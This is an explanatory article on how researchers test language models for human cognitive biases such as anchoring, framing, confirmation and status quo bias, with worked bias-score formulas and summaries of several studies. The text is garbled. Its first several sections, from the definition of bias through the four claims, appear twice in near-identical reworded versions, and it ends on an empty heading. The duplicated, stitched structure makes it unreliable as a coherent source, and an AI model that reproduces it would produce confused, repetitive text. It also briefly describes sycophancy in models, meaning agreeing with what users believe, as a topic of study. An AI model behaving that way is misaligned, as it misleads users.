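# Whether AI Systems Show Human Cognitive Biases When They Seek Information and Make Decisions, and How to Test for It

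## What a cognitive bias is, and what it would mean for an AI system to have one

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning. Psychologists have documented many biases in people since the 1960s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing and from human ratings of their answers, so they may have picked up human errors of judgement along with human knowledge. Researchers now look for these errors in models that answer questions, search for information or choose between options on someone's behalf. "Bias" here does not mean prejudice against social groups, which is a separate subject with its own tests.

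A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment. Someone who overestimates distances whenever the air is hazy has a bias, while someone whose guesses are too long one day and too short the next is just inaccurate. The haze example comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974). People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works because distant objects do look less sharp, but misleads them in poor visibility. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities by similar shortcuts, called heuristics, which are useful on the whole but wrong in predictable ways. Several of the errors persisted when subjects were rewarded for correct answers, so wishful thinking does not explain them. It is therefore reasonable to look for the same errors in a machine, even if it has no wishes.

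### Choosing the standard

To call an answer biased, we have to say what a good answer would have been. According to *Reason and Rationality*, an essay on the psychology of reasoning, critics of human judgement typically hold what philosophers call the Standard Picture, the view that the norms of reasoning come from formal theories such as logic, probability theory and decision theory.

The selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, uses logic as its standard. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Most people pick A alone, or A and 4.

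For probability, the standard is Bayes' rule, which tells you how far to revise a belief when evidence arrives. Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group heard that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

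odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Both groups read the same sketch, so the ratio cancels out when we compare their odds. The first group's odds on "engineer" should therefore have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

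A third kind of standard is consistency, which requires that two descriptions of the same problem get the same answer. It is especially useful for testing language models because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that a certain change should make no difference. It also appears in studies that set out to use a stricter standard. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in a language model as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer that can be computed. Yet it uses a consistency standard for its judgement tasks, which include anchoring, by scoring an answer as accurate when it matches the model's own answer in the version without the trigger.

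The standard used to judge an answer can change whether it counts as an error. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) points out that A and 7 is the only right answer if the question concerns just the four cards on the table. If the cards stand for large populations, as they would in most everyday reasoning, turning over the 7 may be almost pointless, and the popular choice of A looks sensible. The philosopher David Thorstad, writing for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, similarly expects some of the alleged biases of language models to turn out not to be biases when examined closely, but he accepts others as genuine faults.

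### Anchoring, framing and confirmation bias

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, or a first piece of evidence, on a later judgement that it should not affect. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage actually was. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw a 10 and 45 percent among people who saw a 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have and adjust it, but stop too soon.

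A framing effect is a change in choice caused by wording the same facts differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain option. The outcome is the same, but only 22 percent chose it. A reasonable person could prefer either programme, but that preference should not change with the wording.

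Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Nickerson stresses that people usually do this unwittingly, unlike a lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case. A model instructed to argue for one side is acting like the lawyer, so a fair test has to ask it for a balanced inquiry. Nickerson also reports that people treat evidence unevenly even when they have no stake in the hypothesis.

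The definition covers three activities, and a person or a model could be good at one and bad at another.

Biased search is a bias in choosing what to look at. In studies by Mark Snyder and his colleagues, some people prepared to interview a stranger to find out whether the stranger was an extrovert, and others to find out whether the stranger was an introvert. They tended to pick questions to which a "yes" would strongly support the suggested type and a "no" would count only weakly against it. Extroverts and introverts would answer some of these questions in much the same way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answer is nearly worthless as evidence. Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people propose number triplets to discover a hidden rule, also measures search.

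Biased reading affects how people interpret evidence once they have it. John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a test. Viewers who believed the child came from a well-off home rated her performance above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor home rated it below.

Bias can also affect weighing, or how much each piece of evidence counts in the final judgement. Cameron Peterson and Wesley DuCharme had people watch a sequence of coloured chips and judge which of two urns it came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was even by the end. The order of the draws doesn't change the product of their likelihood ratios, so people should have finished undecided. They still leaned towards the urn that the early draws had favoured. One could also call this anchoring on the first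 evidence, as the two labels overlap.

These distinctions determine what a test of a model can measure. Researchers learn nothing about how a model searches if they give it a fixed set of documents. If they let it search but grade only the final answer, they can't tell whether an error came from choosing bad sources or misreading good ones. They also have to define what a model "already believes", which in practice means using something observable, such as a hypothesis in the prompt, an answer the model gave earlier, or the probability it assigned to an answer before it saw the evidence.

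### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that represents its strength. A training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, until it makes fewer of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand.

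In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including text in which people reason badly.

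Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it further on example requests paired with good answers. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict these picks, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. This training rewards answers that raters like, which only partly overlap with accurate answers.

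A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. A search agent writes its own queries and chooses which results to open before it answers, so it can show bias in how it searches, which a plain chatbot cannot. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to believe. It is easy to mistake for confirmation bias because both lead the model to favour an existing hypothesis, but in sycophancy that hypothesis is the user's rather than the model's own. A test can separate the two by presenting the same idea as the user's, as the model's own earlier answer, or as nobody's in particular.

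### Four claims that need different evidence

The claim that language models "have human biases" can mean at least four things, and writers often slide from one to another. A clear example is *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a commentary mostly about social prejudice, which argues within a few pages that models reproduce human bias, exaggerate it and pass it on to people. Each of those statements could be true while the others are false.

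The most modest claim is that a manipulation shifts a model's answers in the same direction as it shifts people's. A paired-prompt test is enough to support this claim. Researchers give the model two versions of a question, control and treatment, that differ only in a detail that should not matter, and repeat this often enough to rule out chance. They need no new human participants, because published studies already give the expected direction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests optimism bias this way. The control version asks how likely some good or bad event is for an abstract person, and the treatment version asks how likely it is for the model itself. I would not rely heavily on this pair, since a language model's real chances of experiencing an event may well differ from a person's.

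## What a cognitive bias is, and what it would mean for an AI system to have one

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, measured against a stated standard of good reasoning. Psychologists have documented many such biases in people since the 1960s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing and from human ratings of their answers, so they may have picked up human biases. Researchers now look for these biases in models that answer questions, search for information or choose between options on someone's behalf. Prejudice against social groups, which is also called bias, is a separate subject with its own tests.

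A bias differs from plain inaccuracy in being systematic. Someone who overestimates distances whenever the air is hazy has a bias, while someone whose guesses run too long one day and too short the next is just a poor judge of distance. The haze example comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974). People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works because distant objects do look less sharp, but it misleads people in poor visibility. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities by similar shortcuts, called heuristics, which are generally useful but lead to predictable errors. Several of these errors persisted when subjects were rewarded for correct answers, so wishful thinking does not explain them. It is therefore reasonable to look for the same errors in a machine, whether or not it has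 wishes.

### Choosing the standard

To call an answer biased, we have to say what a good answer would have been. According to *Reason and Rationality*, an essay on the psychology of reasoning, critics of human judgement typically hold what philosophers call the Standard Picture, the view that the norms of reasoning come from formal theories such as logic, probability theory and decision theory.

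Logic is the standard for judging answers to the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason that *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) discusses at length. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Most people pick A alone, or A and 4.

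For probability, the standard is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far to revise a belief when evidence arrives. Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some heard that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

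odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Everyone read the same sketches, so the ratio cancels out when the two groups are compared. The odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high in the group whose pool was 70% engineers as in the group whose pool was 30% engineers ((70/30) ÷ (30/70)). But the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

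Consistency is a different kind of standard, which requires that two descriptions of the same problem get the same answer. It is especially useful for testing language models because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that a certain change should make no difference. Some studies that set out to use a stricter standard also rely on consistency. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in a language model as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer that can be computed. But for its judgement tasks, which include anchoring, it scores an answer as accurate when it matches the model's own answer to the version without the bias trigger.

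Whether an answer counts as biased can depend on the standard used to judge it. Nickerson points out that A and 7 is the only right answer if the question concerns just the four cards on the table. If the cards stand for large populations, as they would in most everyday reasoning, turning over the 7 may be almost pointless, and the popular choice of A looks sensible. The philosopher David Thorstad, writing for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, similarly argues that some alleged biases in language models turn out not to be biases when examined, while others are genuine faults.

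### Anchoring, framing and confirmation bias

Anchoring occurs when an initial number or piece of evidence pulls a later judgement towards it, even though it should make no difference. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent among those whose wheel stopped at 65. They proposed that people start from the number they are given and adjust it too little.

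A framing effect is a change of choice when the same facts are worded differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain option, and only 22 percent took it, although the outcome was the same. A reasonable person could prefer either programme, so the error is that preferences reversed when only the wording changed.

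Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A person or a model could do one of these well and another badly. Nickerson stresses that the bias is usually unwitting, and contrasts it with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose. A model told to argue for one side is doing the same as the lawyer, so a fair test has to ask it for a balanced inquiry.

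Biased search happens when someone chooses what to look at. In studies by Mark Snyder and his colleagues, which Nickerson reviews, people preparing to meet a stranger had to find out whether the stranger was an extrovert or, for other participants, an introvert. They tended to pick questions to which a "yes" would strongly support the suggested type and a "no" would count only weakly against it. Extroverts and introverts would answer some of these questions in much the same way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answer is nearly worthless as evidence. Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people propose number triplets to discover a hidden rule, also measures search.

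Biased reading concerns how people interpret evidence once they have it. Nickerson's example is an experiment by Darley and Gross, who showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a test. Viewers rated her abilities above her grade level if they believed she came from a well-off home, and below it if they believed she came from a poor one.

Bias can also affect weighing, which is how much each piece of evidence counts in the final judgement. Peterson and DuCharme, also in Nickerson's review, had people watch a sequence of coloured chips and judge which of two urns it came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was even by the end. Likelihood ratios multiply, and their order doesn't change the product, so people should have finished undecided. They still leaned towards the urn that the early draws had favoured. This could equally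 be called anchoring on the first evidence, since that label overlaps with confirmation bias.

These distinctions determine what a test of a model can measure. If researchers give the model a fixed set of documents, they learn nothing about how it searches. When they let it search but grade only the final answer, they can't tell whether a mistake came from choosing bad sources or misreading good ones. To test a model, they also have to define what it "already believes" by something observable, such as a hypothesis in the prompt, an answer the model gave earlier, or the probability it assigned to an answer before it received the evidence.

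### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Such models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

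In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows a little more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including text in which people reason badly.

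Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it further on example requests and answers. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with this second model. This training rewards whatever raters like, which only partly overlaps with accuracy.

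A reasoning model is further trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. A search agent writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and then answers, so it can show biased search in a way that a model with no search tool cannot. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to believe. It is easy to mistake for confirmation bias, because in both cases the model favours a hypothesis that has already been raised. The two differ in whose hypothesis it is, so a test can separate them by presenting the same idea as the user's, as the model's own earlier answer, or without attributing it to anyone.

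### Four claims that need different evidence

The claim that language models "have human biases" can mean at least four things, and writers often shift between these meanings. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue within a few pages that models reproduce human bias, exaggerate it and pass it on to people. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Their commentary is mostly about social prejudice, but it extends the argument to reasoning.

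The most modest claim is that a manipulation shifts a model's answers in the same direction as it shifts people's. A paired-prompt test is enough to support this claim. Researchers ask the model a question in two versions, control and treatment, that differ only in a detail that should not matter, and repeat this often enough to rule out chance. They need no new human participants, because published studies supply the expected direction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests optimism bias this way: the control version asks how likely some good or bad situation is for an abstract person, and the treatment version asks how likely it is for the model itself. This detail may matter, however, since a language model's real chances of meeting a situation may well differ from a person's. Each bias also needs its own test, because a model can show some biases and not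 others. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024), a review of older models, reports that GPT-3 showed three of the six biases researchers tested, including framing.

A stronger claim is that the answers shift by a similar amount under similar conditions. Testing it requires human data on the same or closely matched items, scored the same way and broken down by condition and type of error. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, from families such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and compared the results with published human data. In one of them, the Stroop task, participants name a colour while ignoring a word that may spell a different colour. Conflict between word and colour lowered accuracy in both populations, but it fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent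 in people and from 92.6 to 55.5 percent in the models. The Stroop task measures control of attention, not judgement, but tests of cognitive bias could also find effects that share a direction and differ greatly in size. The conditions also differed, since the models had no time limit and read a colour label where people saw coloured ink. And 51 of the 54 models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading reasoning models.

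Even a match in size would not show that the same kind of process causes the shift in people and models. A person may give the popular answer to the disease problem because a certain loss feels worse than a gamble, while a model may give it because its training data included the problem and the published result. Huang and colleagues make the related point that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a stable feature of a model's computation from a superficial sensitivity to wording. Evidence about process has to come from several sources, including new versions of a problem that the model cannot answer from memory, measurements and interventions inside the model, and formal models of the steps between evidence and choice. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) takes the last approach. It fits a formal model of how an agent samples evidence and draws a conclusion, and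 separates what the evidence supports from any extra preference for an action. A good fit shows that the proposed steps could produce the behaviour, though other steps might produce it too. For similar reasons, Tang and Kejriwal prefer to speak of cognitive "patterns" in language models rather than processes. *LLMorphism* (2026), which is about the opposite mistake of seeing people as language models, also warns against inferring a similar cognitive architecture from similar language.

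The last claim is that people who use a model become more biased. Showing this requires an experiment on people, because tests of the model alone don't measure its effect on users. The experiment should randomly assign people to work with the model, without it, or with a deliberately altered version, then measure their own judgements against a stated standard, ideally again after they stop using the model. A biased model might do no harm if its users discount what it tells them, though automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, makes that less likely. Even an unbiased model could make its users more biased by faithfully answering a series of one-sided questions.

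A model's biases might come from its training or from the exchange with the user. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) suggest in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* that models inherit biases from human-written documents. Instruction tuning or human ratings may add to these biases or create new ones. Possible sources in the exchange include the wording of the question, the order in which information arrives, what the user appears to believe, and how much reasoning the model can do before it answers.

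## Tests that change one irrelevant detail in a prompt

Paired-prompt tests are the quickest way to look for cognitive biases in a language model. They don't require access to the model's internals, so researchers can cheaply test many models for many biases.

Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt were among the first to borrow the method from psychology. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), they used known human biases to guess how Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would fail. Codex made predictable errors depending on how they framed the prompt, and its code shifted towards solutions they had included in the prompt as anchors. Later researchers moved from code to the kinds of judgement and choice that psychologists had tested in people.

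### Building and scoring a pair

The tester starts with a scenario, such as a marketing manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on social media. The control prompt describes the scenario and asks for a decision. To test anchoring, the treatment prompt could repeat the control prompt word for word and add a question that mentions a number, for example "Do you intend to allocate more than 90%?" The tester gives the model each prompt in a separate conversation so that one answer can't affect the other.

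Both prompts offer the same answer scale, such as 11 options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. This lets the tester subtract one answer from the other. But the order of the options can also shift a model's answers, so a careful tester reverses it in half of the prompts.

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The tester therefore runs each version of the prompt many times and compares the averages. Repeating one scenario only shows what the model does in that scenario, so a good test also needs many scenarios, preferably new ones that can't have been in the model's training data.

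The simplest bias score is then:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and each answer is an option number from 1 to n. The factor k is +1 if the manipulation moves people up the scale and −1 if it moves them down. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model answers the budget question 50 times in each version, and its average answer is option 5 (40%) in the control version and option 7 (60%) with the 90% anchor. People's answers move towards a high anchor, so k is +1 and s = (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2, which means the model's average moved by a fifth of the length of the scale. If single answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 options, the difference between two averages of 50 answers has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/50) = 0.3 options. The difference here is 2 options, more than six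 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

With a 10% anchor, people would move down the scale, so k would be −1 and a fall from option 5 to option 4 would score 0.1. But if the 90% anchor had lowered the average to option 4, the score would have been −0.1, meaning that the model moved in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan found this for most of the biases in one set of experiments.

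### Thirty biases in twenty models

Simon Malberg and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used this design in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They picked 30 biases that appear often in management research and wrote a pair of templates for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated 200 scenarios about managers in 25 industry groups and filled the gaps in the templates. The team created five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 in total. They checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three. Running the tests on all 20 models cost less than $800.

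They score each pair separately and average afterwards. In its most common form, their score is:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k again sets the sign. Unlike the simple score, this one divides by the larger answer, so it depends on where on the scale the answer moved. For answers in percentages, a rise from 40 to 60 scores 20/60, or 0.33, while a rise from 10 to 30 scores 0.67 and one from 80 to 100 scores 0.2. The simple score is 0.2 in all three cases. A fuller version of the formula replaces each answer with its distance from a reference point. If that point is the 90% anchor in the invented example, the rise from 40 to 60 shrinks the distance from 50 to 30, which gives 20/50, or 0.4.

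The same behaviour can therefore score 0.2, 0.33 or 0.4. Malberg and colleagues report an average anchoring score of 0.39, but this does not mean the models moved 39 percent of the way along the scale. Their scores are useful for comparing models on the same test, but much less so for comparing the size of a bias across studies.

The 20 models all date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Most average scores were positive. Information bias, the tendency to seek information that can't affect the decision, had the highest average, 0.54, and framing averaged 0.41. Scores varied widely between models. On anchoring, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.29 and WizardLM-2 7B −0.05. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on anchoring but 0.00 on confirmation bias. All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, though this is a fairly easy criterion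 to meet with 20 models.

In tests of two biases, the models on average leaned strongly in the opposite direction from humans and favored change. One was status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is already in place. The other was the disposition effect, in which investors sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between how biased a model was and its size or general ability. For this comparison, they used the average absolute score, which ignores direction and rises with inconsistent answers as well as with bias. As a check, they included a dummy model that chose options at random. Its ordinary scores averaged about zero, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any real model (0.32 to 0.41). Low scores can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had one of the lowest at 0.32, but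 it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

The anchor in these tests may also be relevant to the decision. The subjects in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment saw a wheel of fortune produce the number. But the prompt "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" doesn't show that a program drew the number at random, so a model could reasonably treat it as a hint about what is normal. Some of the measured anchoring may therefore be a sensible response.

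### Counting biased answers without a control

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. Working with psychologists, the team wrote 220 template scenarios, filled in each one in 25 ways, and produced every prompt at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background and extra facts. The models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, and gave over 2.8 million responses. A program matched each free-text response to one of the possible answers, and the team counted how often it was the answer a biased person would give. This rate is a different measure from a bias score, though the two are easy to confuse. Its averages ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 percent.

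These percentages aren't compared with a control answer, so they don't show how often a model would have given the same answer anyway. In one illustration, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so taking the certain 100 counts as biased. But a cautious player might do that under any wording, and a model that chose at random would count as biased half the time. A more convincing illustration offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. Picking the second is a mistake, because the first succeeds 89 percent of the time.

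The results varied widely by bias. The table shows the share of answers that fitted each bias for three 2024 models, calculated from Knipper and colleagues' scores. Phi-3.5-mini and the larger phi-4 are Microsoft models, and QwQ-32B-preview is a reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Bias | Phi-3.5-mini | phi-4 | QwQ-32B-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.9% | 1.1% | 10.2% |
| Availability (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) | 21.8% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
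| Framing | 73.8% | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| Prospect theory (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain) | 48.7% | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| Anchoring | 46.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Interpretation (reading good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event) | 33.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Representativeness (judging likelihood by resemblance to a type) | 57.2% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| Overattribution (explaining behaviour by character, ignoring circumstances) | 61.7% | 51.4% | 52.5% |
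| Average | 43.0% | 26.4% | 28.6% |

The low figures for confirmation bias call for some caution. In one test question, the model reads a description of flu-like symptoms and a doctor's remark that it might be strep throat, then chooses which medicine to request. Because the prompt contains all the evidence, a question like this can reveal bias in how the model weighs evidence, but not in how it searches for it.

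Larger models tended to show less bias, though the paper is inconsistent about the size of the reduction. According to the abstract, having more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias in 39.5 percent of cases, while according to the introduction, 39.5 percent is the largest reduction. Malberg and colleagues found no such trend with model size, but they used different models and a different measure, so the two results don't directly conflict.

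More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases. Availability bias fell by up to 14.9 percent, but overattribution rose by up to 8.8 percent. Part of the improvement may be unsurprising, since accurate information about air safety should help when a friend's story about an emergency landing makes driving seem safer than flying.

### Advice on climate policy

Two studies from 2026 used paired prompts to test advice people might really ask for. In the first, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked for status quo bias.

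ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one such pair of prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second prompt, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

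The team built 24 such scenarios from four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, presenting the policy once as new and once as existing at each level. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 in all. Varying the trade-off was a good idea because a model could reasonably support a policy when the trade-off is small and oppose it when the trade-off is large. To be consistent, the model only has to change its answer at the same percentage whether the policy is new or already exists.

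The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots backed existing policies 70 percent of the time and new ones 34 percent of the time. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

Press coverage has made the effect sound larger than it is. In *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, DeWeerdt (2026) wrote that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. The 7.5 is an odds ratio, while the rate itself roughly doubled, from 34% to 70%. Those percentages give an odds ratio of (70/30) ÷ (34/66), or about 4.5. The published figure is probably higher because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the prompts.

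Doubling the rate of approval for existing policies is probably unjustified. One could defend a mild preference for them, since repeal has drawbacks of its own and an established policy has presumably survived some scrutiny.

The study also covered everyday choices, with weaker results. ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of status quo bias in recipe or home heating suggestions; 40 percent of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21 percent of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. Chatbots were more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the team calls this finding tentative. The changed detail is clearly relevant in this case, because someone who already drives an electric car probably likes them and may have a charger at home.

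Malberg and colleagues found the opposite of the policy result, since their models leaned towards change. But *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports considerable status quo bias in a choice adapted from a classic experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. Simulated decision-makers divided a budget between highways and car safety, and each version of the prompt presented a different split as the current one. GPT-4o showed less bias than the other models, but still showed some. Malberg and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so the choice of task may explain the disagreement better than the choice of models. A status quo score seems to describe how a model handles one kind of question, and treating it as a general trait would be risky.

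### Advice on investments

The second study, *Artificially Biased Intelligence: Does AI Think Like a Human Investor?* (January 2026), covers financial decisions. Javad Keshavarz and Stace Sirmans of Auburn University and Cayman Seagraves of the University of Tulsa gave 48 models 25 pairs of prompts for each of 11 biases, according to LeCompte in *AIs Only Human?*.

Schmitt (2026), in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*, gives two examples. In the first, models read either that a bond has a 90 percent chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or that it has a 10 percent chance of losing it. The two statements are equivalent, so a change in the recommendation is a clear framing effect. The models were much more likely to recommend the investment under the positive wording. In the second, the prompt contains everything needed to value a share today, and the treatment version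 adds that the share traded at $50 a year ago. The old price influenced the models' valuations.

Newer models were less prone to framing and anchoring, but they showed much stronger loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Loss aversion is harder to call a mistake than the other two. For a client about to retire, a large loss may matter more than a gain of the same size, and a good adviser would take that into account. Whether a loss-averse answer is an error therefore depends on the client's aims, as stated in the prompt.

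*Managing LLM Bias in Investing*, a report from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, also found framing effects across nine OpenAI models in hypothetical scenarios, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). The effects were strongest when the models assessed drawdowns (falls in a portfolio's value from its peak) and the chance of keeping a client.

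### From a shifted answer to its cause

If a model reliably answers the two prompts in a good pair differently, it is sensitive to something it should ignore, but the test doesn't show why. The chatbot in the wind turbine example might advise keeping the policy because its training data contains more caution about repealing policies than about declining to adopt them. It might also be sycophantic, since a staffer whose side already has the policy may seem to want it defended. The Waterloo pairs can't easily separate these explanations. A third prompt could help, in which a rival party created the existing policy and the staffer wants to repeal it. If the chatbot still advised keeping the policy, sycophancy would be a less likely explanation. LeCompte notes that Keshavarz and colleagues suggest several possible sources for the biases they found, including human-written training data and rewards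 for answers that seem helpful at the expense of consistency.

A pair of short prompts also can't show what happens over a long task. An agent that sees last year's share price early in its research might later find enough better information that the old price stops affecting its estimate. Or it might base its first estimate on that price and then look mainly for companies and forecasts that make the estimate seem reasonable. To tell which happens, researchers have to record what the agent looks up after seeing the price.

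## The same tasks given to people and to models

A paired prompt can show that an irrelevant detail shifts a model's answers, but not whether it would shift people's answers as much. Researchers need results from people who did the same task before they can call a model's bias "human-like".

Published results can only partly replace new tests on people. Many of the classic experiments are decades old, and researchers often reword the questions before giving them to a model, so nobody knows how people would answer the new version. Researchers can solve this problem by giving the same questions to a new sample of people.

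Suppose a number in the question raises the average estimate by 10 points in people and by 12 in a model. The effect has the same direction and a similar size in both. But if people's estimates range from 5 to 90 while the model gives almost the same figure every time, the model is a poor substitute for a group of people. The effect may also respond differently to a change in conditions. If explaining that a wheel of fortune picked the number halves the effect in people but not in the model, different processes probably cause it. Researchers need to make the same comparisons in experiments on nudges before they can say that an AI agent is as easy to steer as a person.

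### Preferences and beliefs

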